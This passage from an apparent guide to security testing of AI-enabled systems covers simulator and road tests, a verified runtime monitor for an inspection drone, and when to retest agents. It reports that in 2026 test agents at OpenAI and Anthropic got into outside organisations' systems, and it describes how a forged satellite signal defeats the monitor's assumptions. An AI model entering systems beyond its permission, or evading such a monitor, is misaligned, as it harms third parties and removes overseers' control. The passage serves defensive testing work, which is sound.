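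The road tests included only roughly one run for each disturbance and strength, and a single clean run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The disturbances were also not designed by an attacker. The study could use only those that the car's computers could generate in real time, which excluded a detailed snow model that took about 35 seconds per scan.

Simulators allow far more runs than real-world tests, with no danger to anyone and a full record of each run. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, and most of the attacks in them took place in a simulator. However, none of the studies attacked a learned component that estimates the vehicle's position or controls its movements, possibly because such components are hard to simulate faithfully. Dstl recommends gathering evidence about the test environment as well, since a system can do very well in a simulator that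 doesn't match the conditions it will face in use.

The power company could simulate thousands of flights to see whether obstacles trap its route planner, which works on positions and distances. Tests with simulated pictures of painted insulators would be less convincing, because the result might depend on how the simulator draws paint. The company should repeat a sample of the simulated trials on a real pylon, including some that the system passed, because repeating only the failures would not reveal attacks that the simulator missed.

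Field tests can also reach other people's property. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), an AI agent looked for weaknesses in consumer robots, including a lawnmower and a window cleaner, starting with only the product's name. Human operators stepped in when the tests reached the vendors' cloud systems. Testers should not rely on the agent to stay out of such systems, because in 2026 test agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations.

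### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written requirement for every input that satisfies the stated assumptions, rather than for a sample of inputs. The proof also covers inputs that no attacker has devised yet. Topcu and colleagues explain that formal verification has had limited impact on autonomous systems because the systems' surroundings are partly unknown, their learned parts can be too complex to analyse, and often nobody has written down precisely what they should do. For example, nobody can state in mathematical terms what a cracked insulator looks like in every photograph.

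Engineers can still verify a small conventional program that checks the learned component's decisions. Narisetty and colleagues cite three requirements from the 1970s for such a monitor: every action must pass through it, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. A monitor on the drone could reject any command that would take the drone outside a permitted corridor, regardless of the planner's or image model's output. Dstl notes that engineers need less confidence in the AI component if they have confidence in a simple monitor, though a machine isn't much use if its monitor keeps stopping it.

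The proof's guarantee depends on its assumptions. The monitor keeps the drone inside the corridor according to its estimated position, and a forged satellite signal can make that estimate wrong. The drone could then leave the corridor and fly over a motorway even though the proof is still valid. Each assumption is therefore a target for testing, and testers can concentrate on these instead of the code already verified.

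### When to test again

Dstl advises retesting whenever the data, algorithm or hardware changes. Hardware matters because the computer on a drone may store numbers less precisely than the one used for training, which can change a model's answers.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of the image model | Altered photographs, with a fresh search for patterns that fool the new version, then the chain to repair orders |
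| New language model behind the agent | Every route from outside text to a consequential action |
| New tool or permission | Every route that could end in the new action |
| New source of text | Every route that starts from the new source |
| New computer or image library | The image tests, on the drone's own hardware |
| Newly published attack | The components it could affect, even if nothing in the system has changed |

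Rerunning only the old attacks on a new model is a common mistake. Those attacks show whether old weaknesses have returned, but the new model may have different weaknesses, and its developer may have trained it on the old attacks.

If the company's agent has six routes from outside text to a consequential action, 300 trials of each take 1,800 runs. A new source of text that opens three more routes adds 900. Computers can run these trials overnight after every change, but the company couldn't fly 1,800 inspections each time a vendor updates a model. It could run the software trials automatically and save test flights for changes that affect flying or perception.

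The company also has to know when a system has changed. A vendor may update a model without changing its name, so the contract should require either notice of updates or a fixed version. Agents that can save memories or edit their own instructions, as the six in the laboratory could, may change from one night to the next without anyone releasing an update. The company could compare these agents' saved files with the version it last tested and rerun the trials if they differ.
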